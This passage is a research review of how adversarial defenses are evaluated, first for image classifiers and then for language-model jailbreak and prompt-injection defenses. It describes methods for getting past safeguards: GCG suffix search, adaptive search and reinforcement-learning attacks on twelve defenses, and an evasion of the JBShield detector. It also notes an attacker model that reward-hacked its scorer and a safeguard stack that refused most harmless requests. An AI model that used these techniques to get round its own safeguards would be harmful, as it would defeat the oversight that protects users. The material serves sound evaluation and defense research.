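In all five, the tester compares two attacks, one of which should be stronger. If the weaker one does better, the supposedly stronger attack is faulty. This comparison takes no new attack ideas and little extra computing. It can't show that a defense is sound, though, since both attacks may fail for the same reason and still come out in the expected order. The paper warned that its list might not cover every case of masked gradients.

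Many later authors still treated the five signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues describe this trend in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) and argue that the signs are not sufficient, particularly for defenses that inject random noise into the network. By then researchers also had longer checklists and AutoAttack, a ready-made set of strong attacks.

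## Audits, standard attacks and tests of the attack itself, 2019 to 2022

After the 2018 results, readers had little reason to trust the accuracy reported for a new defense. Over the next four years, researchers tried to fix this by publishing advice on how to attack defenses, re-attacking recent ones by hand, building a standard attack that anyone could run, and devising tests of the attack itself.

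### The 2019 checklist

The advice came from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues. They included Athalye, who with Carlini had broken most of the 2018 defenses; Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation; and Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood their attacks. The paper turned the warning signs from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* into routine checks and added many more.

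Some items concern what a paper should include: a precise threat model, the accuracy on unaltered pictures, every setting of every attack, the code and the trained model. Without the code and model, an auditor has to rebuild the defense before testing it. The researchers who attacked the 2018 defenses spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them.

Other items concern the choice of attacks. Authors should adapt an attack to the complete defense and also try at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that sees only the classifier's final label, and one that transfers examples from a similar model. Running several near-copies of PGD adds little to running one. Authors who use adversarial training should also test with an attack they did not train on.

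A tester can also look for the reason an attack fails. If a defense makes random choices, the tester can fix them all to one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. The tester can also remove the parts that are supposed to provide security and attack what remains. If the model still seems robust, that suggests something else is breaking the attack. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on models known to be insecure or deliberately built that way.

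The simplest check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues argue that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on changes to the image, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and researchers have sometimes needed a million steps of a white-box attack.

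Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their list as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy them all. The list helps authors find mistakes others have made, if they use it to attack their own work as hard as they can.

### Thirteen defenses re-attacked

By 2020 most authors were following the main advice, which was to test defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the papers reported adaptive attacks, although at least three did not. Tramèr and colleagues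 used known techniques, such as BPDA and EOT, to break or weaken every defense, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly from one plateau to another. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but doesn't show where the next one lies. The designers intended this, and they reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training.

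They had run their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. For a test that did not depend on gradients, they transferred examples from an independently trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks trained from different random starting weights can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

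The new attack measured the slope over a wider area by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the picture at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations of the network per picture. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. An adversarially trained network of the same basic design keeps more than 40% accuracy without k-winners-take-all, so adding it had made adversarial training worse.

A second defense, ensemble diversity, failed for a much more ordinary reason. It trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels, in the hope that a picture that fools one will not fool the others. The paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. It used many attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD and ran for ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps from the original picture reach the edge of the permitted region only if they all go the same way.

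Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that at ε = 0.02 the defense had apparently beaten a leading adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8%, and that the original paper did not discuss this. They started from the original paper's code and gradually strengthened the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
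| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs from different starting points | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Adding steps at the start would have exposed the problem immediately. After 250 steps, more steps made no difference, so the attack would have passed the doubling check with accuracy at 10% when the true figure was zero. The check can detect a search that stopped too early, but not one that has converged on a poor solution.

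An attack can fail because it optimizes the wrong objective, and more searching won't fix that. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, and in one version the picture gets the label of the detector with the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right", but the original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong detectors. A change that raises every score equally, including the correct one, doesn't change the label. Tramèr and colleagues' attack took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and they think a much larger drop is unlikely.

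This kind of audit can refute a claim about a particular defense. It doesn't measure how often published defenses fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They did report every defense they picked, and they say some of the techniques may still improve robustness in another form. Reusing the thirteen attacks isn't enough to test future defenses, since for any given attack somebody can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively.

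### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing attacks by hand takes skill that many authors lack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observe that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 advice had reported inflated robustness figures. They blame the need to tune attacks for each new defense. To avoid this tuning, they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance, so the result does not depend on the tester's skill or effort.

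Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted region. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture found so far. The search thus moves from wide exploration to fine adjustment. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack sets at 100.

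One version maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein introduced, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here z<sub>true</sub> is the logit of the true class, z<sub>wrong</sub> is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the classifier is right and its three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the logits were 100 times larger, as in a network with defensive distillation, the loss would be −200/400, which is still −0.5. Cross-entropy gradients can round to zero on such a network, but rescaling the logits doesn't change this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

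The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel the picture. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts a picture as a success for the defense only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because any one attack can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD and 35.82% against Square Attack, but 0% against each of the other two.

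Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower accuracy than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception scored 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine further tests of randomised defenses, accuracy fell every time, by more than 10 points in seven.

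The corrections changed the ranking of the defenses, much as the 2018 attacks had. The accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defense had seemed far better, with a reported accuracy of 66.9%, but fell to 26.93%.

One handwritten-digit classifier came with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, which made it possible to check how close AutoAttack had come to the worst case. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so no attack within the threat model could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. Most models have no such proof, and for them the AutoAttack figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and don't present it as the strongest possible attack.

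*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models submitted by researchers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a flag, added to the benchmark later, that marks an entry as suspect when Square Attack reduces the model's accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. The flag automates the check for one of the 2018 warning signs.

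A leaderboard makes results comparable and stops authors from scoring well by choosing an easy attack. A defense may still score well because it happens to resist AutoAttack's four attacks. Four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also faced AutoAttack, which only partly broke two of them. For instance, Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy on a version of k-winners-take-all with a reported 52.4%, while the hand-made attack left 0.16% on a similar version. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defenses that detect and reject adversarial pictures.

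Pintor and colleagues found warning signs even among ordinary classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard. They attacked five recent models with untargeted versions of Auto-PGD and set no limit on how much the pictures could change. Such an attack should always succeed, but it failed on two to five of the ten pictures for each model. The test was small and left out half of AutoAttack's components, and Pintor and colleagues did not go on to break the models. The results suggest that the search sometimes gets stuck, but they do not show how far off the published accuracies are.

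### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Until 2022, critics who doubted an evaluation usually had to break the defense to prove their point. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare this to rejecting a mathematical proof only when somebody disproves the theorem, even though finding a faulty line in the proof is enough. They wanted a similar way to check attacks, so they developed a planted-weakness test called the binarization test. It gives the attack a modified model in which an adversarial example certainly exists, and the attack has to find one.

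Most image classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of features and a final layer that weighs the features to choose a label. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the final one. For each test picture x, the tester takes these steps:

1. Generate random variations of x that lie well inside the permitted distance ε, and others that lie at exactly ε.
2. Run all of them through the feature layers.
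3. Train a new final layer that puts x and the nearby variations in class 0 and the distant ones in class 1. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs have about the same range as the original's. The attack then meets the same numerical difficulties as before.
5. Run the original attack on this new two-class model, starting from x. Each distant variation is within the permitted distance and gets a different label from x, so it is an adversarial example.
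6. Run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes queries.

The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The random search shows how hard the test was, because a high score means little if random guessing does about as well as the attack.

The tester can make the test harder by moving the new dividing line closer to the distant variations, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with one defense and three attacks of known strength. The original PGD attack had reduced the real defense's accuracy to 32.32%, Auto-PGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks' scores fell, while FAB's stayed perfect.

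Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example escapes the detector, and the attack must find one that also escapes. In the other, the attack must find an example that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, eleven of which other researchers had already broken. The original evaluations of nine of those eleven failed the test. The evaluations of the two unbroken defenses also failed, and these two cases are more persuasive because the test cast doubt on them before anyone had a working attack.

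The attack used for one of the two scored 0.04, so it missed the planted weakness on 96% of the pictures. A mistake in the evaluation code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected it and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on the other defense ignored its detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

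Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved each picture away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the predicted and true labels always agree in the modified model. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

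An attack with a low score can still break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses scored below 0.95, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

Passing is therefore necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, but not sufficient. The planted example belongs to an artificial problem with two classes, and a real weakness may be harder to find. Testers also have some freedom in setting the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random search. Testers eager to pass could make the test too easy, so readers need to see random search's success rate next to the score.

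### Indicators of attack failure

The planted-weakness test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor and colleagues traced failures of gradient attacks to six causes and wrote an automatic check for each.

| What went wrong | What the check looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the picture | Averaging, as in EOT |
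| Lost success | The search found an adversarial example, moved on and returned a picture that fails | Keep the best picture found |
| Search cut short | The best loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The picture fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

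The check for a search cut short detects much the same problem as doubling the steps, without a second run. Lost successes were newly discovered and surprisingly common. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last picture of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defenses, most of which earlier work had already shown to be badly evaluated. At least one check gave a warning for each original evaluation. The original attacks left the defenses with 32% to 95% accuracy, and after the remedies none kept more than 9%. For defensive distillation, the checks detected missing gradients, and an attack on the logits reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. The checks gave no warnings for two models with sound evaluations, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

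The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, and two of the checks still gave warnings for some pictures. This fits with the audit, where an attack that used more computation had cut the accuracy of a version of the same defense almost to zero.

These checks apply only to attacks that follow gradients, whereas the planted-weakness test works with any kind of attack. People must still make the hardest repairs, which are choosing a new loss and adapting an attack to a whole defense, because Pintor and colleagues could not automate them. The researchers compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. A stronger attack may still succeed even if no check gives a warning.

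### Image robustness in 2026

Of the three remedies, the standard attack has become the most visible in practice. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and its leaderboard still ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much accuracy on unaltered pictures a defense gives up compared with an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary networks to make that comparison possible. The most recent robust models come closer to the ordinary networks than early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

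The 2019 checklist is still used, including for problems it was not written to address. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) cites the checklist's doubling check and applies the same reasoning to language models whose weights an attacker can retrain. The paper runs the same attack for longer to see whether a defense's protection lasts.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) credits standardised attacks such as AutoAttack with having "largely resolved" reliable evaluation for image classifiers. That is fair for ordinary classifiers, which give AutoAttack usable gradients and don't reject any inputs, but detectors and other unusual designs still need an attack made for them. The same paper reports that language-model jailbreaks have had no equivalent of AutoAttack. A standard jailbreak attack would have to work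 without access to the model's weights, get through any filters around the model, and do so efficiently. No earlier method had met all three requirements.

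## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses, 2023 to 2026

By 2022, researchers who tested image classifiers had a checklist, a standard attack and several ways to tell whether an attack was working. When the field turned to language models, most authors went back to weaker tests. Nasr and colleagues think adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse in 2025 than testing of image defenses had been ten years earlier.

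### Why text made testing harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models made problems in adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and the threat model limits how much each pixel may change. With jailbreaks, people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and the attacker may type anything. Some inputs, such as a request to repeat a passage the user supplied, produce harmful text without revealing any weakness. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless against a classifier because anyone can retrain one to give wrong labels.

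Searching for attacks is harder with text than with images because text is discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel's value by a thousandth, and the gradient predicts the effect fairly well. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't make changes that small. Replacing one token with another is a larger change, and the gradient can be a poor guide to its effect.

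Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known attempt to use gradients anyway. It adds a suffix x to a harmful request q and looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start its answer with an agreeable phrase y:

$$\min_{x}\; -\log p_\theta(y \mid q \oplus x)$$

Here ⊕ joins the two texts, and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability assigned by the model with weights θ. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe each round of the search. GCG computes the gradient for every position in the suffix and uses it to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries a random batch of single replacements on the model and keeps the best one.

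The gradient only narrows down the candidates, so the attacker still has to run the model on each one that remains. Nasr and colleagues say the attack usually tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, which takes 256,000 runs for a suffix of 20 tokens. Even then, the suffix only makes the model more likely to begin its answer agreeably, and a harmful answer may not follow. Human experts routinely do better than automated attacks of this kind.

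The answer then goes to a judge, and Rando and colleagues list several ways a language model can fail in this role. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. An input that fools the model may also fool the judge. A defense that uses the same judge as its output filter would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

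Because automated search was slow and human testers were expensive, many authors reused fixed lists of jailbreaks and injections from earlier papers. Others ran GCG unchanged, on a small budget. The old prompts had worked on some earlier model, so blocking them doesn't show that a defense would block other attacks.

Rando and colleagues also report counterarguments to their pessimism. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. A third is that safeguards that work most of the time may be enough, though that depends on how many times the attacker is willing to try.

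### R2D2 and circuit breakers

Adversarial training had been the most durable defense for images, so researchers tried it on language models. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, came with R2D2, a model trained against GCG.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% success rate against R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack combined a hand-written template, sometimes adapted to the model, with a random search for a suffix that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. It used no gradients. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts built around worked examples, which look very different from GCG's short, garbled suffixes. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks had failed against PGD in much the same way.

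Circuit breakers are a defense that retrains the model so that any internal activity associated with harmful content leads to nonsense instead of an answer. The original tests included an attack on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and reached 100% success on both released models, according to Derya and Sunar. An attacker needs the model's weights to alter the embeddings, and the altered numbers need not correspond to any real text. But Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% using ordinary text.

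Testing with GCG alone would have missed the weakness of a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compares several attacks on this model, each with 512 answers from the model per request. GCG succeeded on none of 100 harmful requests. The paper's own attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), succeeded on 62% of the 60 requests it had trained on and 72% of the other 40, according to an automated judge.

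### Twelve defenses attacked again

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates above 50%. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which covers twelve defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

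The audit considers attackers with white-box access, black-box access with output probabilities, and black-box access to outputs alone. In all three cases the attacker has plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how long it would last. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure.

All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose inputs, score them, select the best and update the method. They ran this loop in four ways.

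- **Gradients.** They used GCG, but against only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model made five attempts in a row at each case, seeing the result and a score each time. It did this in 32 separate sessions, and training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well. The attacker could also read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
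- **Search.** A language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

| Class | Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
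| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist known jailbreaks | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Turns harmful answers into nonsense | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the user's part of the input | Every case tried |
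| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's request to instructions in data | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 90% or more for each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | The same, with different training | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Bypassed in every case |
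| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again on a neutral task and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

The tests used different benchmarks and models, so the table doesn't rank the defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the prompt-injection results come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading data that may contain injections. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and they succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. AI agents have since attacked MetaSecAlign with methods they devised themselves.

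Both defenses that rely on a secret failed. Data Sentinel assumes that an injection will stop the model from repeating the key. The attack redefined the user's task but left the model able to repeat the key, so the text passed as safe. MELON assumes that an injection will cause the same tool calls whatever the agent's task is. Without any information about MELON, the search still found injections that worked only during the user's real task, and it succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model. Given MELON's description and code, it quickly began producing injections that behaved differently in the two runs.

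AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether the model had no defense or any of the seven that Nasr and colleagues tested. Anyone using that attack to test a new defense on this model could therefore have reported a 0% attack success rate even if the defense did nothing. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended ones.

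GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this.

### People against search

The search attack and the human participants both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each.

Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, and the group counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. The search ran only once per scenario, although its results varied a good deal between runs. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The large group was clearly a stronger attacker than the search, but these figures don't show that a typical expert was stronger.

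Most human attempts failed. In one challenge with MELON and a Gemini model, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% on the same task without a defense. But a persistent group still got past MELON, so the 0.4% figure alone would greatly understate what determined attackers could do.

Nasr and colleagues advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since authors know best where the weaknesses may be. They also ask authors to make it easy for others to do the same.

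### Judges that miscount

An automated attack can raise its score without doing what its designers intended. In an attack on StruQ, the attacker model could choose both the input and the phrase that the target was supposed to output. It learned to fill the input with repetitions of one string, which language models tend to continue. This raised the score but revealed nothing about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking and recommend looking at what attacks do as well as how they score.

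*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits jailbreak judges using more than 6,400 human labels. The answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four established judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Combining their verdicts did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

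The sample was hard because people had labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise, so the result doesn't mean that judges do no better than chance on all answers. But attack success rates count exactly these flagged answers, so mistakes among them matter most.

Attacks that make many tries benefit most when the judge mislabels harmless answers as harmful. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and resubmits it, up to 10,000 times in this study. Even if the judge rarely mislabels a harmless answer, it probably will at least once in thousands of tries. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for these false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

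A tester can make a rough correction for the judge's errors by having people check some of the flagged answers. If a share p of them are really harmful and an attack produced K flagged answers to one request, the chance that at least one of the K is really harmful is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. With p = 0.2, one flagged answer gives a 20% chance and ten give 89%. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful because it may make the same mistake on ten similar answers. The calculation still shows why *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

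A weak attack lowers the measured jailbreak success rate and a lenient judge raises it, so a reader can't tell whether a reported rate is too high or too low unless people have checked the answers. Prompt-injection tests have less of this problem because the test environment can record whether the agent took the injected action, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### Attack budgets and casual misuse

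The strongest objection to the audit concerns the resources its attacks require. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* argues that they need immense computing power, manual adaptation to each defense and access to proprietary models, a combination few real attackers have.

The complaint is fair for reinforcement learning but less so for the search. When the search succeeded, it usually did so early, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the defense and model. However, it had access to the target model's outputs and, for the filters, to how suspicious each one rated the text. Somebody who plants an injection in a hotel review wouldn't see the outputs or the ratings.

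*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) took those advantages away. Its attacker isn't told which defense is running, only how many users' agents a given injection has hijacked. After each attempt, a language model uses the results so far to guess what kind of defense is active and write a new injection. On an agent running GPT-4o mini, five defenses had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero, and this attacker got past four of them at least some of the time. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. That is well below the 71% in the larger audit, so the attacker's resources do matter, though the models differ. But even an attacker with very limited resources can get past a filter that blocks every ready-made injection.

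Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks and are worth having as one part of a larger system. A developer can reasonably claim that much, but should also measure how many fewer tasks the agent completes with the filter on. With Protect AI's filter, a Gemini model completed 39% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 74% without it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built tasks in which the agent must follow some legitimate instructions in outside data, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. The Protect AI and PIGuard filters often wrongly flagged these instructions as injections, and with either filter the agents completed almost none of the tasks.

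### Stronger attacks in 2026

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful topics and the other with jailbreak attempts. It flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG modified to evade it. They did not describe the modification in detail, so Derya and Sunar, who could find no public code for it, designed their own.

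Derya and Sunar first changed GCG's objective to suppress the activity that leads a Llama 3 model to refuse. This weakened refusals, but JBShield caught nearly all the prompts, and the attack succeeded only 6.1% of the time. Next they tried only to lower the harmful-topic signal, and the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Their final attack combined the two aims and succeeded 53.4% of the time. The jailbreak signal stayed strong throughout, but JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both signals.

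These percentages leave out requests for which the search never produced a candidate suffix. The search produced one for 94 of 100 requests in the 50% attack and 88 of 100 in the final attack. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, so the final refinement did not increase the number of successes. Either attack still casts serious doubt on the reported 0%. Against the full version of JBShield, which is also designed to correct the model's internal activity, the final attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

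Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that compares activity across several layers with the pattern for ordinary prompts. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They rightly gave that attack full knowledge of the defense, but the 7%, like JBShield's 0%, comes from the people who designed the defense, so the new defense needs the same kind of outside test.

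#### A standard jailbreak attack

IHO is meant to do for jailbreaks what AutoAttack did for image classifiers. An attacker model writes several prompts for each harmful request, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attacker is then trained to write prompts more like the high-scoring ones and less like the others, and the cycle repeats. IHO needs only the target's answers, so it can attack a model and its filters together.

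Adding a filter to the circuit-breaker model reduced IHO's success from 62% to 35% on the training requests. No other attack in the comparison exceeded 13%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests after training on that model and 92.5% after training on a different one. The best earlier attack tested reached 27.5%.

An attacker trained on a judge's scores may just learn to fool the judge. To check this, one of the researchers labelled a sample of flagged answers without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. Automated judges had overstated success by as much as 213%, and the corrected rates were lower, especially for circuit breakers. IHO still did considerably better than the strongest earlier attack.

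A high IHO score is good evidence against a defense once people have checked the answers, but a low score is weaker evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with an attack tuned to that defense, though they used different requests and a different judge. IHO also worked less well when its training model and its target differed greatly in robustness.

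#### More rounds and more layers

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacker model see each response and change its approach over 15 rounds. The defending model treated every round as a new conversation. Attack success was 0% to 1% in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15. Some of the increase may come from having more tries, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success.

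The choice of attacker mattered too. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Defending models with similar averages also differed widely in individual scenarios. Attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% against Claude and 7% against GPT.

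Developers often respond to persistent attackers by adding more safeguards. If two safeguards let through shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 5.5%.

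Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether real safeguards fail independently. They attacked seven safeguards separately on a small open model and recorded which harmful requests got past each one. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

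The formula applies to two safeguards that see the same prompt, but these attacks used a different prompt for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the assembled stack. Wherever they could measure the difference, more attacks got through than the separate results had predicted. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, more than the predicted 60%.

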